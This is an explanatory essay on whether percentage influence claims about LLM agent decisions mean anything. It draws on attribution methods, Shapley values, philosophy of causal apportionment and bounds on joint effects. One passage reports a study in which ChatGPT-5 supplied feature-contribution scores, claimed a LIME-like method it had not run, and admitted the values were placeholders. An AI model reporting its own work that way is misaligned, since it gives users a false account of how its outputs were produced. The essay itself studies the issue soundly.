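# Whether percentage influence claims about LLM agent decisions are meaningful

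## What a percentage influence claim says

A percentage influence claim is a statement that some factor accounted for a given percentage of a decision, such as "The agent issued the refund 28% because of its memory." Engineers and auditors make such claims about AI systems, some software computes them, and an AI agent will usually supply one if a user asks. Rent's share of a household budget can be checked by adding up the bills, but a decision has no such amounts to add. To get a percentage, someone has to compare what the agent did with what it would have done under other conditions, and then decide how to turn that comparison into a number.

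An LLM agent is a large language model, a program trained on text to predict what comes next, connected to tools and memory so that it can act as well as write. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as a loop. At each step, the model receives the history so far (the user's request, its own earlier reasoning, stored memories and tool outputs) and produces the next action. The paper defines attribution as giving each component of that history a score for its contribution to a chosen action. In one of the paper's cases, an agent retrieved a memory of earlier refunds that had earned high scores, then refunded a customer who had only asked about a late parcel.

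### The refund example

The arithmetic is easier to see with a simpler, hypothetical agent that decides whether to refund a customer who complains. Its prompt may contain a memory of past refunds, a line of company policy that favours refunds, both, or neither.

| Memory of past refunds | Policy line | Probability of a refund |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0.01 |
| present | absent | 0.10 |
| absent | present | 0.50 |
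| present | present | 11/12 (about 0.917) |

The *factors* are the things the agent received or could use that someone assigns influence to, here the memory and the policy line. The *outcome measure* is the number whose change needs explaining, here the probability of a refund. The *baseline* is the comparison case, here the same prompt with both factors deleted. Together the factors raise the probability from 0.01 to 0.917, a total effect of 0.907. Alone, the memory adds 0.09 and the policy line adds 0.49, which makes 0.58. The remaining 0.327 is the *interaction*, the part of the total effect that appears only when both factors are present. A factor's *share* is the percentage of the total effect assigned to it.

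The 28% in the opening claim comes from giving the memory its own 0.09 plus half of the interaction, 0.253 in all, and dividing by 0.907. The policy line gets the other 72%. (For two factors, this equal split is what the Shapley value prescribes, a rule from game theory.)

So one percentage summarizes four probabilities, and readers can't recover them from it. Suppose a second agent's probabilities, in the order of the table, are 0, 0.28, 0.72 and 1. The memory's share is still 28%, but the two factors don't interact, so the memory adds 0.28 with or without the policy line. A third agent's probabilities are 0.5000, 0.5028, 0.5072 and 0.5100. The share is again 28%, although the two factors together raise the probability by only one percentage point. Deleting the memory would take the first agent from a near-certain refund to about a 50% chance of one, but would make no practical difference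 to the third.

### Five choices behind the number

In machine learning, scoring a model's inputs is called feature attribution. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every such method relies on assumptions. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that for language models the scores "carry no fixed meaning" until the analyst specifies the model score, what stays fixed, the output, the generation process and the features eligible for credit. The number in a percentage claim about an agent depends on the chosen list of factors, the outcome measure and its scale, the baseline, and the rule for dividing credit among the factors.

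A factor gets no share of the influence if the analyst leaves it off the list. The customer's complaint is present in all four rows of the refund table, and the agent would hardly refund anyone without it, yet its share is zero because nobody listed it. Nguyen gives a measured case in which a language model answered 120 questions and an attribution method scored everything in the model's context as it wrote each next word. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution and the question 25%. An analyst who listed only the prompt would give the model's own words nothing, even though the model and its answers would be the same. The shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides a factor. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept an income-prediction model fixed and changed only how the explanation represented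 a person's age, from an exact number to one of twelve ranges. The weight of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and its rank among the features fell from first to fifth.

The outcome measure could be the probability of a refund, the probability of the agent's exact reply, or how closely the reply resembles some other text. If the memory also makes the agent apologise at length, the last two measures include the apology in the memory's influence.

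Even a fixed outcome measure can be expressed on more than one scale. One alternative to probability is log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), which spreads out values near 0 and 1. In the refund example the memory multiplies the odds of a refund by 11 whether or not the policy line is there (from 1:99 to 1:9, or from 1:1 to 11:1), and the policy line multiplies them by 99. On the log-odds scale these effects add with no interaction, and the memory's share becomes log 11 divided by log 1089, or 34%. Both probability and log-odds are in common use. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which traces a model's reply to sentences in its prompt, uses log-odds because probabilities cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. According to DataRobot's *SHAP reference*, written for users of that company's machine-learning software, the attributions for most yes-or-no predictions add up in log-odds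 and not in probability. Changing the scale can change the order of the scores as well as their size. When Nguyen moved between probability, its logarithm and the model's raw score, the resulting rankings of prompt words correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order.

An analyst can set the baseline by deleting the memory or by replacing it with a bland one or a memory of refusals, and each choice measures something different about the agent. Sarpong and Commey describe a case with two interacting features where one baseline gives each feature half the credit and another gives one feature all of it. The choice also matters in practice. *FACTS-MAS* (2026), for example, combines forecasts from several agents and measures each agent's contribution against the last observed value, so an agent that merely repeats that value contributes zero. Without that baseline, the same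 agent would receive a share of the forecast despite adding no information.

The remaining choice is how to divide the interaction of 0.327. The memory's share is 10% if it is assigned none of the interaction, 28% if it is assigned half, and 46% if it is assigned all of it. All three figures come from the same four probabilities, baseline and scale, so no further experiment on the agent could determine which one to use.

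### A share, a pattern or a degree of confidence

People also use percentages of this sort for largely unrelated quantities. The opening claim gives a share of the effect in one decision. Other claims give a share of the variation across many cases, and the two shares can differ completely. Suppose every prompt the refund agent receives contains the policy line, half of them also contain the memory, and nothing else differs. The probability of a refund is then either 0.50 or 0.917, depending only on the memory. The memory explains 100% of the variation across cases and the policy line explains none, although the equal split still gives the policy line 72% of the effect in a decision where both are present.

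Weights that hold over many decisions are claims about variation. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) asked models how heavily they weigh attributes such as ceiling height when choosing between condos, on a scale from −100 to +100. A large weight on ceiling height may accurately describe how a model chooses, but ceiling height contributes nothing to a choice between two condos with equal ceilings. Such weights can be very stable. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fits weights to the verdicts of LLM judges, models that compare other models' answers, and the weights from two halves of one judge's data agree closely (reliability 0.911 to 0.986). The paper presents them as a description of the judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. *FACTS-MAS*, which bases its weights on each agent's past accuracy, similarly warns that they "should not be interpreted as causal effect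 estimates". One reason is that an agent can get a low weight merely because another agent brings the same evidence.

A confidence score is different from a percentage of influence. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) prompts an agent to judge a claim true or false and give its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. That number is about whether the answer is right. It doesn't divide the decision among factors, so 72% confidence does not mean that something else accounted for 28% of the decision.

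### Causing an output and supporting it

"Because of" is also ambiguous. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish two things that researchers had both called attribution. *Corroborative* attribution finds sources that support a statement, as a citation does. The same sources would support the statement whichever model produced it. *Contributive* attribution finds sources that made the model produce the statement, which depends on what the model would have produced without them. Worledge and colleagues had training documents in mind, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the prompt. In their example, a model misreads a fact in a document and writes something false. Contributive attribution should find the misread passage, even though corroborative attribution may find nothing because no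 passage supports the false statement.

A percentage influence claim is contributive, meaning that it concerns what affected the agent's decision, so a list of good reasons for the decision is not evidence for the claim. In the refund case, a guideline in the company's files may fully justify the refund but have had no influence, because the agent never opened the file. The memory of past refunds did influence the decision, although it is no reason why this customer deserves a refund.

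The evidence has to come from interventions, which are often easy to arrange for agents, since a tester can delete the memory and run the agent again. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods for predictive models compute associations, which count as causal effects only under assumptions that users seldom state. Rerunning an agent avoids much of that problem and would establish the four probabilities in the refund table as causal facts about the agent. However, the reruns would not establish how to divide up those facts to get 28%.

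### Where the numbers appear

Commercial software has reported such percentages for ordinary predictive models for years, but vendors calculate them differently. In Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for forecasting*, the percentage attached to each feature describes its importance to the model as a whole. For a single forecast, the service instead reports how far each feature moved the result from a baseline, such as median sales. Google advises users to choose the baseline carefully because the values "might change significantly" with it. Fiddler, which sells tools for monitoring models, shows a percentage for each feature of a single prediction. It divides the feature's attribution by the sum of the absolute values of all attributions. Two features that push a prediction up by 0.5 and down by 0.4 therefore appear as 56% and −44%, although the prediction moved by only 0.1. DataRobot averages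 over many rows of data and rescales the result so that the top feature is at 100%, which doesn't mean that feature was the whole cause. Under that convention, the 72 and 28 of the refund example would become 100 and 39.

Research tools now do the same for agents. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) runs an agent with many different subsets of its tools, measures how similar each reply is to the reply with all tools available, and computes Shapley values from the similarities. On a mathematics query, the calculator scores 0.72. By the method's own formula, exact scores add up to 1 minus the similarity of a reply written with no tools. That similarity need not be zero, so a score of 0.72 is not necessarily 72% of the total. Horovicz also notes that the scores do not directly measure what two tools achieve only in combination.

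Some influence figures come from the models themselves. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three models to decide whether two database records describe the same thing and to score how much each part of the records contributed to the decision. The prompts defined what a score should represent but not how to derive it. When asked afterwards how it had produced the scores, ChatGPT-5 most often described LIME, an established procedure that alters the input many times and fits a simple formula to the results. In several replies it admitted that the values were "illustrative placeholders". None of the three models had run a formal procedure. The scores for whole fields were often almost unrelated to the scores for the words inside those fields.

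People want influence percentages for different purposes. Horovicz lists debugging, dropping tools that cost money and add little, and helping users judge how far to trust an agent. A rough score near zero is enough to justify dropping a tool. Qian and colleagues are concerned with accountability and governance. Hwang and colleagues point to rejected loan applicants who want to contest the decision, auditors who look for discrimination, and companies with a legal duty to explain their decisions. In those settings the size or rank of a score can decide a dispute, and the party that computes it may benefit from a particular result. Hwang and colleagues imagine a lender that fears a lawsuit over age discrimination. The lender keeps its model but regroups the ages so that age appears to matter little in the explanation it provides.

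## Whether a joint effect can be divided among its causes

Some joint effects can be divided into shares. Sober's 1988 paper *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 1994) starts with a particle that gravity and electricity accelerate together. Classical physics gives the acceleration that each force would produce without the other. These two figures add up to the actual acceleration, so nobody has to choose a rule for dividing a remainder. If gravity alone would produce 6 units and electricity alone 4, gravity accounts for 60% of the total.

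Sober contrasts the particle with Jane, whose height depends on her genes and her environment, and for whom the same procedure fails. Jane would have no height if she had genes but no environment (no womb, food or oxygen), and she would not exist if there were an environment but no genes. The two separate effects therefore add up to zero, not to her height. Even someone who knew what the genes and the food did at every stage of her growth would find no set of centimetres that was due to the genes alone.

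According to Sober, the two cases differ because gravity and electricity both exert force, so their contributions have a common unit, whereas those of genes and nutrition do not. *Comparing apples with oranges* (Northcott, 2005) reports Sober's example of an imaginary plant whose genes and environment each add "height particles" to it. That plant's height could be divided between its genes and environment, but real plants don't grow that way.

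Sober also separates the question of how much a cause contributed to an effect from the question of how much difference it made. For the particle, the answers are the same, since gravity's contribution is the difference it made. For Jane, only the second question has an answer. The difference her genes made depends on which other genes they are compared with and in which environment, so an investigator has to find or specify those alternatives before measuring it. That requires looking beyond her single case, at other people or at Jane under other conditions.

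Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974) makes a similar argument using the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks is a fair measure of his contribution. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd. Lewontin, a geneticist, concludes that when causes interact, assigning quantities to the causes of an individual event is conceptually impossible, so better instruments would not help.

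Biologists had a standard way around this, the analysis of variance. Instead of dividing one plant's height, it asks how much of the variation in height among many plants goes with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment. Lewontin objected that the resulting percentages describe a particular population, not how its members grow. If all the plants in a field have the same genes, genes explain none of the variation in height, however much each plant depends on them. Even if a trait has a heritability of 1.0, meaning that genes explain all the variation in it, a simple change of environment can alter it completely. Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variation, if the remaining plants are the more sensitive ones.

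Sober makes the point with one plant in two experiments. Suppose a corn plant of strain A, grown with fertiliser, is 100 cm tall. In the first experiment, it grows beside plants of strain B, which respond to fertiliser exactly as strain A does, and half of all the plants get no fertiliser. Every difference in height then comes from the environment, and the effect of genes is zero. In the second, it grows beside a dwarf strain, and the plants get one of two equally effective brands of fertiliser. Every difference then comes from the genes, and the effect of the environment is zero. The plant grew the same way in both experiments, so neither zero can measure what its genes or its environment contributed to its 100 cm.

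The percentages for the refund agent are equally unstable. The memory explains all the variation if only the memory differs between prompts, and none of it if only the policy line differs. If all four rows of the refund table are equally common, the memory explains about 12% of the variation, the policy line 82% and their interaction 5%. The same refund, with both factors in the prompt, could belong to any of these three sets.

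For that single refund, the sceptical argument does not dispute the 9 points that the memory adds alone or the 49 that the policy line adds alone. It applies to the other 33 of the 91 points, which disappear if either the memory or the policy line is removed and, like Jane's height, depend on both causes. A sceptic can accept every probability in the table and still deny that any particular number of those 33 points belongs to the memory. The claim that the agent issued the refund 28% because of its memory then resembles a claim that the mortar built 28% of the wall, since it depends on splitting the 33 points in half, and nothing in the agent corresponds to that split.

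### Strengths that add up to more than 100%

Robert Northcott, a philosopher of science, thinks this conclusion is premature. In *Partial Explanations in Social Science* (2012), he defines the strength of a cause as the level of the effect with the cause minus its level with a stated alternative, with everything else unchanged. The definition works for a single event, and the effect can be a probability. Anyone who prefers ratios can apply the formula to the logarithm of the effect.

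Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, applies this definition to Sober's puzzle. In an invented example, a corn plant of an expensive strain, grown with the best of three fertilisers, is 145 cm tall. Its genes have a strength of 145 cm compared with no genes at all, and its environment has the same strength compared with one in which nothing grows, such as interstellar space. A farmer would instead compare the best fertiliser with the average of the other two, a difference of 45 cm, and the expensive strain with the average of the other two strains, a difference of only 7.5 cm. The same formula can therefore show that genes and environment are inseparable or that the environment matters more, depending on the comparison. Northcott concludes that no single answer exists, and a farmer doesn't need one, because the best purchase depends on the options available.

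On this account, the genes and the environment each have a strength of 145 cm. Northcott sees no paradox, because the two together also have a strength of 145 cm and no figure exceeds the total effect. He thinks it is a mistake to picture a fixed amount of credit that the causes must share. In the refund example, removing the memory while the policy line stays lowers the probability by 42 points, and removing the policy line while the memory stays lowers it by 82. Those are 46% and 90% of the total effect. They add up to 136% because both include the 33 joint points, as they should if each figure describes what would happen if that cause were removed.

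Northcott also denies that causes need a common unit for their strengths to be compared. Suppose a man calls his small dog just as a gust blows it towards him. Calls and gusts have no common unit, but it still makes sense to ask how far the dog would have moved with only one of them. Northcott's test is whether at least one cause could have produced some of the effect by itself. Genes and environment fail this test because neither can produce any of the effect alone. The memory and the policy line pass because each raises the probability of a refund on its own, so comparing their strengths can be informative even though they have no common unit.

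Comparing causes in a common unit can even mislead. At Waterloo the British and the Prussians together defeated Napoleon, and Northcott assumes, with most historians, that neither could have won alone. On that assumption, the two armies were equally strong causes of the victory, however many soldiers each had, because the victory required both. The same error is possible with prompts. A memory may take up forty lines and a policy only one, but the number of lines or words measures the length of the text, not how much the decision depended on it.

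When epidemiologists study diseases with several causes, the shares they assign to each cause can total more than 100%. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, use published rates of lung cancer among workers: 0.12% with neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. Suppose a worker had both exposures and developed lung cancer. If the rates reflect causation and neither exposure ever prevents cancer, there is an 85% chance that the cancer would not have occurred without the smoking, and a 79% chance that it would not have occurred without the asbestos. These necessity shares add up to 164% because a cancer that needed both exposures counts toward both shares.

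A court dividing damages cannot order payments totalling 164%, so Luo and colleagues add a rule. A factor that caused the cancer alone bears all of the responsibility. Two factors bear half each if the cancer needed both, or if either would have been enough. If the cancer would have occurred anyway, neither bears any. Smoking then gets 51.77%, asbestos 45.57%, and the worker's background risk the remaining 2.66%. The even split is an assumption. Luo and colleagues defend it as treating active causes alike, and they expect legal or practical context to fix such rules in advance. Courts have used very different rules. In a British asbestos case that Luo and colleagues describe, the UK Supreme Court assigned full responsibility to workplace exposure that had raised the risk of disease by only about 18%.

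Northcott's reply to the sceptics succeeds in giving the memory a definite degree of influence, 42 points, which anyone can check by deleting the memory and rerunning the agent. But the strengths he assigns to different causes can add up to more than 100%. A reader who learns that the memory "accounted for" 46% of the decision will assume that 54% remains for everything else, yet the policy line here has a strength of 90%.

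### Whether one thing can be more of a cause than another

Several philosophers hold that causation, or a cause's contribution to an effect, comes in degrees. On that view, "How much did the memory contribute?" has a correct answer, as "How tall is Jane?" does. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, review the arguments for this position and find them unconvincing.

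One argument that causation comes in degrees appeals to intuition. When psychologists ask people how far X caused Y, many choose a point in the middle of the scale. But Baron and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had low confidence in their middling answers, which suggests that they were expressing doubt about whether X was a cause at all. A more serious argument appeals to practice. People blame a driver who was texting more than one who was watching the road, courts make one party pay more than another, and scientists rank the factors behind a pandemic's death toll. Defenders of degrees argue that if these practices are reasonable, they must track real degrees of causation.

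The defenders disagree about what the degrees are. Some measure how necessary a cause was, and others how close it came to being sufficient. Other proposals use closeness in time to the effect, the amount of energy or another conserved quantity that passes from cause to effect, or the strength of a causal power. These measures can rank the same causes in opposite orders. When lightning starts a forest fire, oxygen is more necessary than the lightning, because a careless smoker might have started the fire anyway but nothing burns without oxygen. The lightning comes much closer to being sufficient, since forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn.

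The customer's complaint in the refund example is like the oxygen in a fire. Without it the agent would hardly refund anyone, so it is at least as necessary as the policy line. But when the prompt has the complaint without the memory or the policy line, the agent gives a refund only 1% of the time, and adding the policy line raises that to 50%. So whether the complaint or the policy line was "more of a cause" depends on the measure.

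Baron and colleagues propose replacing degrees of causation with the graded facts that underlie them. Suppose two people each release ten litres of poison into a lake, and nearly all of one person's share evaporates. The other person is more to blame because they caused more pollution, and adding that they were "more of a cause" gains nothing. When the effect has no amount, as with a death, Baron and colleagues appeal to an underlying graded fact, such as how much an action raised the probability of the effect. The same approach would apply to a refund, which the agent either issues or doesn't. An auditor can report that deleting the memory lowers the probability of a refund by 42 percentage points, without converting this into a degree of causation.

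They use their own five-author paper to argue that no single measure is *the* degree of causation. Suppose one author had the idea without which the paper would not exist, another put in most of the hours on routine work, and a third wrote most of the words. Each fact matters for something, such as who deserves gratitude or who should do the revisions. But the question of who contributed most has no sensible answer until we say what kind of contribution we mean.

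Someone might try to combine the measures into an overall score. Baron and colleagues reply with a theorem about combining voters' rankings, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Applied to measures of causation, the theorem sets four conditions for a method of combining them. The method should handle any pattern of rankings, and it should rank one cause above another whenever every measure does. How it ranks two causes should not depend on how a third one ranks, and no single measure should always decide the result. Arrow proved that no method for producing a complete ranking meets all four conditions when there are at least three items to rank. Baron and colleagues infer that some pairs of causes have no overall order, and that degrees of causation therefore cannot settle who is most responsible.

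This argument is weaker against numbers than against rankings. Arrow's theorem assumes that only the order of the items is available, but the refund table also gives the size of each effect. The memory adds 9 percentage points when it is the only factor, and removing it from the full prompt subtracts 42. An analyst can average these two figures and divide by the total effect to get the 28% in the original claim. This calculation is consistent with the theorem, but the analyst still needs a reason to weight the two figures equally.

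The objections still allow some comparisons. Removing the policy line would matter more than removing the memory, and the policy line also gets the agent further by itself, so "the policy line mattered more than the memory" holds on either measure. Baron and colleagues also restrict their argument to causes of particular events. They find it plausible that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity across a population, and a claim about how an agent behaves over thousands of prompts is closer to that kind of claim than to one about a single refund.

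### Reporting a range

Even if no argument settles how to divide the 33 joint points, an analyst can still work out how much the answer depends on them. Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, does this for two causes, each either present or absent. The work is meant for advertisers who want to know what each ad added to a campaign, and for economists who study packages of policies. The quantity to divide is the combined effect, which is the actual outcome minus the outcome with neither cause. A decomposition is any rule that splits this effect into two numbers that add up to it, and many decompositions are worthless. Marketers, for example, often give all the credit for a sale to the last ad the customer saw, even if that ad had no effect.

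Weitze calls a rule a *causal decomposition* if it gives each cause the whole of the effect it has alone, plus some fraction, from none to all, of whatever the two produce jointly. In the refund example, assume that neither factor affects whether the other is present. (If the policy line made the agent look up the memory, for instance, there would be further joint parts to divide.) The only joint part is then the interaction of 0.327. Write λ for the fraction of it that goes to the memory, so that

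memory's part = 0.09 + λ × 0.327

policy line's part = 0.49 + (1 − λ) × 0.327

Moving λ from 0 to 1 and dividing by the total of 0.907 gives the *attribution bounds*, the smallest and largest share that each factor can receive. The memory's share ranges from 10% to 46%, and the policy line's from 54% to 90%. The Shapley value, where λ is one half, is one point within these bounds.

The upper ends, 46% and 90%, match the figures from Northcott's definition. Each correctly gives the effect of removing that factor, but they cannot both be shares because each includes all the joint points.

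Weitze supports the definition with four properties that a causal decomposition should have:

- *Linearity*: if the outcome is a sum of two quantities, such as spending on fruit and spending on vegetables, the credit for the sum is the sum of the credits. Multiplying the outcome by a constant, as in a change from dollars to cents, multiplies the credit by the same constant.
- *No Credit for No Effect*: a cause that did not or could not occur, or that never changes the outcome, gets nothing.
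- *No Blame for No Harm*: a cause that always helps, and helps at least as much when the other is present, never gets negative credit.
- *Symmetry of Causal Changes*: a rule that rewards one cause for triggering the other must apply the same reasoning when one cause blocks the other. This has no bearing on the refund example, where neither factor affects the other's presence.

He proves that a decomposition has all four properties if and only if it is a causal decomposition. The proof excludes the marketers' rule but allows any value of λ from 0 to 1. Someone who wants a single number has to add and defend another principle.

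The bounds also put Sober's examples on the same scale as the others. The table gives the results of Weitze's formula for the invented accelerations, Northcott's corn plant, the refund and the lung cancer rates.

| Case | First cause alone | Second cause alone | Jointly | Bounds, first cause | Bounds, second cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity and electricity | 6 units | 4 units | 0 | 60% | 40% |
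| Genes and environment | 0 cm | 0 cm | 145 cm | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| Memory and policy line | 9 points | 49 points | 33 points | 10% to 46% | 54% to 90% |
| Smoking and asbestos | 0.83 points | 0.55 points | 3.01 points | 19% to 87% | 13% to 81% |

Sober's two verdicts are the extremes here. The particle has exact shares, while for the plant, assigning a cause any share from none to all of the effect is equally good. The refund lies between them. Its bounds don't overlap, so the policy line gets more than half of the effect under every causal decomposition. For lung cancer the bounds overlap widely, so although Luo and colleagues' even split puts smoking ahead of asbestos, another causal decomposition could reverse the order.

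Weitze applies the method to two real experiments. In one, people read a news story about either Latino or European immigrants, and researchers then measured the readers' anxiety and their hostility to immigration. Weitze treats the choice of story and the reader's anxiety as the two causes. Their combined effect on hostility was 0.451 standard deviations. The story's part lies between 0.037 and 0.156, or 8% to 35%, and anxiety's part lies between 0.295 and 0.413, or 65% to 92%. Much of the width of these ranges comes from readers whom the story made anxious, because that part of the effect can be credited to either cause. At the lower end of its range, the story's effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at the upper end it is clearly positive. A researcher could therefore play the story's influence down or up by choosing among respectable methods. Anxiety gets substantial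 credit under any of these methods, but this depends on a strong assumption, because the experimenters assigned the stories at random but could not assign anxiety.

The other experiment took place in Jamaica, where researchers gave toddlers with stunted growth a food supplement, psychosocial stimulation, both or neither, and a later team recorded their earnings as adults. Random assignment meant that neither treatment could cause the other, and their interaction was close to zero, so the bounds on each treatment's contribution are tight: 0.172 to 0.178 for stimulation and −0.060 to −0.053 for the supplement, in units of log earnings. The estimates themselves are still imprecise, and the combined effect of 0.119 is not statistically significant. As percentages of that combined effect, the contributions would be roughly 145% to 150% for stimulation and −50% to −45% for the supplement. So even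 when an effect can be divided almost unambiguously, the percentages no longer look like shares if the causes work in opposite directions.

The range of 10% to 46% for the refund covers only the ways of dividing the joint effect once the outcome measure, its scale and the baseline are fixed. On the log-odds scale the refund example has no interaction, so the bounds narrow to a single figure, 34% for the memory. Linearity allows a change from dollars to cents but not from probabilities to log-odds. The same agent can therefore have wide bounds on one scale and exact shares on another, so whoever reports the shares still has to defend the choice of scale. The theorem also covers only two causes, while an agent's prompt may hold dozens. Weitze divides average effects, so the bounds in the refund example apply to the probability of a refund over many runs, not to what produced the refund in any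 one run.

Weitze does not recommend using attribution, with or without bounds, to make decisions. Anyone who can state a decision problem fully and carry out the solution should solve it directly, and the best decision can be clear even when the bounds are wide. Suppose the company wants the probability of a refund in such cases to fall below 20%, and can delete one of the two factors. Deleting the memory leaves the probability at 50%, and deleting the policy line lowers it to 10%. The company can therefore tell from the refund table that it should delete the policy line, without knowing either factor's share.

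He thinks the bounds are useful for communication when the eventual decision is still unknown, when something prevents people from carrying out the best policy, or when readers with different purposes need a short summary. A published account of why an agent issued a wrong refund could be such a case, since customers, engineers and regulators would all read it. If it gave the share as "between 10% and 46%, depending on how one divides the joint effect" instead of 28%, they would learn how much the choice of division matters.

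## The case for Shapley values as a principled division

Weitze's four properties allow the memory's share of the refund to be anywhere between 10% and 46%, so anyone who wants one figure needs a further principle. The usual candidate is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide earnings among people who earn more together than apart. Each person's share is the rise in the group's earnings when they join, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

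For an agent, the factors replace the people and the outcome measure replaces the earnings. The refund example has only two possible orders.

| Order of adding | Memory's credit | Policy line's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, then policy line | 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.090 | 0.917 − 0.10 = 0.817 |
| Policy line, then memory | 0.917 − 0.50 = 0.417 | 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.490 |
| Average | 0.253 | 0.653 |

As shares of the total effect, these averages are the familiar 28% and 72%.

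For more factors the calculation is the same but longer. Write v(S) for the outcome measure when only the factors in the set S are present, and n for the number of factors. The Shapley value of factor i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change when i joins S. Each extra factor doubles the number of sets to test, so five factors require 32 measurements and twenty require more than a million.

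### Four axioms and what they prove

The averaging procedure may look like one recipe among many. Its defenders rely on a theorem that derives it from four requirements, or axioms:

- *Completeness*: the values add up to the difference between the actual case and the baseline.
- *Symmetry*: two factors that make the same difference to every set of other factors get the same value.
- *Null player*: a factor that never makes any difference gets zero.
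- *Additivity*: if one outcome measure is the sum of two others, a factor's value for the sum is the sum of its two values.

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four axioms, and the refund example shows why. Its total effect is the sum of 0.09 from the memory alone, 0.49 from the policy line alone, and 0.327 that occurs only when both are present. The null player axiom and completeness assign the 0.09 to the memory and the 0.49 to the policy line. The two factors are interchangeable in the joint effect, so symmetry gives each of them half. Additivity then lets us add the pieces, so the memory gets 0.09 + 0.163 = 0.253. A table with any number of factors can be broken up in the same way. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes the Shapley value as an equal split of each joint effect among the factors that produce it.

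By the theorem, anyone who accepts the axioms and has already settled on the factors, outcome measure and baseline must use the Shapley division. However, the theorem concerns a single rule for all possible tables, as Sarpong and Commey make explicit. The refund table alone does not force the answer of 28%. Both factors affect the outcome and they are not interchangeable, so a 50–50 split of this one table would satisfy completeness, symmetry and the null player axiom. The 28% follows only if the analyst treats this table consistently with the simpler tables that add up to it.

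The theorem also does not cover the choices made before credit is divided. Il Idrissi and colleagues stress that the axioms "govern only the aggregation process" and that no way of dividing credit can correct a badly chosen outcome measure. The same axioms therefore give the memory one share on the probability scale and a different share on the log-odds scale.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list several methods that all use Shapley's formula but divide credit for the same prediction differently, largely because they treat absent features differently. They conclude that this makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". They then prove uniqueness again for a version that uses one fixed baseline and states the axioms as properties of the model itself. The proof needs extra axioms for features that come in amounts, such as temperature. One example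 is that switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit must not change the credit. The original four axioms are enough for a memory that is either in the prompt or not, but the analyst must still choose the baseline.

### The best case for averaging over orders

Shapley values work best when causes are redundant. *MeClear* (2026), which presents a system for removing harmful memories from an agent, covers such a case. Suppose two stored memories contain the same bad advice, and either one is enough to lower the agent's success rate by 40 points. Deleting one changes nothing because the other still does the damage. Each memory's leave-one-out effect is zero, so an engineer who relied on that measure would keep both. *MeClear* proves that averaging over the orders in which the memories can be added avoids this problem. In each order, the first memory gets the full 40 points of blame and the second gets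 none, so each averages 20.

Shapley values are also attractive because they are complete. They count each joint effect only once, so they add up to 100%, whereas Northcott's strengths for the two factors add up to 136%. A reader who learns that the memory has 28% can therefore correctly infer that the other 72% was assigned elsewhere.

Defenders can also justify the axioms without mentioning money. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that a feature the model never uses should obviously get nothing, and that the question itself requires completeness, since the analyst has asked for an account of the whole difference. They also defend linearity, a slightly stronger form of additivity, arguing that attribution forces a complicated function into a sum and so should at least preserve any parts that are already sums. Il Idrissi and colleagues note that weighting all orders equally is the maximum-entropy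 choice, which assumes the least about which factor comes first. An analyst with no reason to put the memory before or after the policy line therefore has some reason to average over both orders.

### Scoring an agent's tools

Horovicz's AgentSHAP applies the formula to the tools an agent can call. It needs no access to the model's internals and works as follows:

1. The program gives the agent a prompt and all its tools, and keeps the reply as a reference.
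2. It removes each tool in turn and runs the agent again on the same prompt.
3. It runs the agent with a random selection of the other possible sets of tools. Eight tools form 256 sets, and in the published experiments the program would try about 130 of them.
4. It converts every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and measures how similar each one is to the reference. This similarity is the outcome measure, v(S).
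5. It puts the similarities into Shapley's formula.

Because the reference is the agent's own reply, the scores measure influence on that reply, not its quality. If a faulty calculator returns a wrong number and the agent repeats it, the calculator can still score highly. That is appropriate for an influence claim, but a fall in similarity is not necessarily a "quality drop", as Horovicz calls it. Similarity of meaning is also a loose measure of a decision, because two replies that differ by one digit can have very similar embeddings even when only one is correct.

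Horovicz tested the program with GPT-4o-mini and executable tools from the API-Bank benchmark. In the first experiment, the agent had three tools and answered nine prompts, and the program scored the tools three times for each prompt. The expected tool always had the highest score. The sets of scores from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.945, where 1 would mean identical proportions. But cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the scores, and for the prompt "Calculate (5+6)*3" the calculator's score ranged from 0.74 to 0.98.

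In a second experiment, removing the highest-scoring tool lowered similarity to the original reply by 0.67 on average, while removing the lowest-scoring tool lowered it by 0.05. Horovicz takes this as confirmation that the scores reflect real importance, but it is weak confirmation because the similarity after removing a tool is already an input to that tool's score.

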